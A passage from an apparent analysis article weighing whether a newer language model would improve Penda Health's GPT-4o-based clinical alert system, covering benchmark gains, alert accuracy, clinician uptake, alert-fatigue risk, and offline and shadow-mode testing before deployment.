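Switching models is technically simple, since the same prompts can go to any general-purpose model. A clinic could pick a stronger model, a cheaper one, or one that runs on servers in its own country.

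Newer models are better at medical questions. OpenAI reports that scores on HealthBench, its own test of health conversations, doubled from GPT-4o to o3. Ophthalmology Times reported that by April 2026, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for clinicians had outscored physicians' written answers on a professional version of that test. OpenAI has released newer models since. A newer model would probably spot more of the errors that GPT-4o missed.

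It is less clear how much a better model would help at Penda. The panel already rated 92% of GPT-4o's red alerts safe and appropriate, so even a perfect model could improve at most 8% of them. Officers fully followed only about 20% of the alerts, and a better model would not necessarily change that. But physicians also found errors in a third of the treatment plans that GPT-4o had marked green, so OpenAI goes too far in concluding that "model performance is no longer the limiting factor." A stronger model would probably help most by catching those errors.

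A model with more medical knowledge could also make things worse at first, because it may flag more problems. If it raised the share of visits that start with a red alert by 10 percentage points, Penda's clinicians would get pop-ups in about 24,000 more visits a year. Some would be valuable, but others would be requests for a longer history, which Penda worked for months to remove. A slower model could also undo the improvement in response times.

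Penda can check much of this before clinicians see any difference. It could run old visits through the new model and compare the colors with physicians' ratings of the same visits. Outside researchers could do the same with the data Agweyu and colleagues have promised to release. Penda could then run the new model in shadow mode during live visits, measuring its speed and counting its alerts while clinicians still see the old model's output.

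These tests would take weeks and cost little, so they suit models that change several times a year. They would show whether the new advice is better, but not whether clinicians follow it or patients recover. A disappointing result with GPT-4o does not prove that a newer model would fail. But supporters who expect better results from a newer model also need new safety evidence, because detecting no harm with GPT-4o does not show that its replacement is safe.
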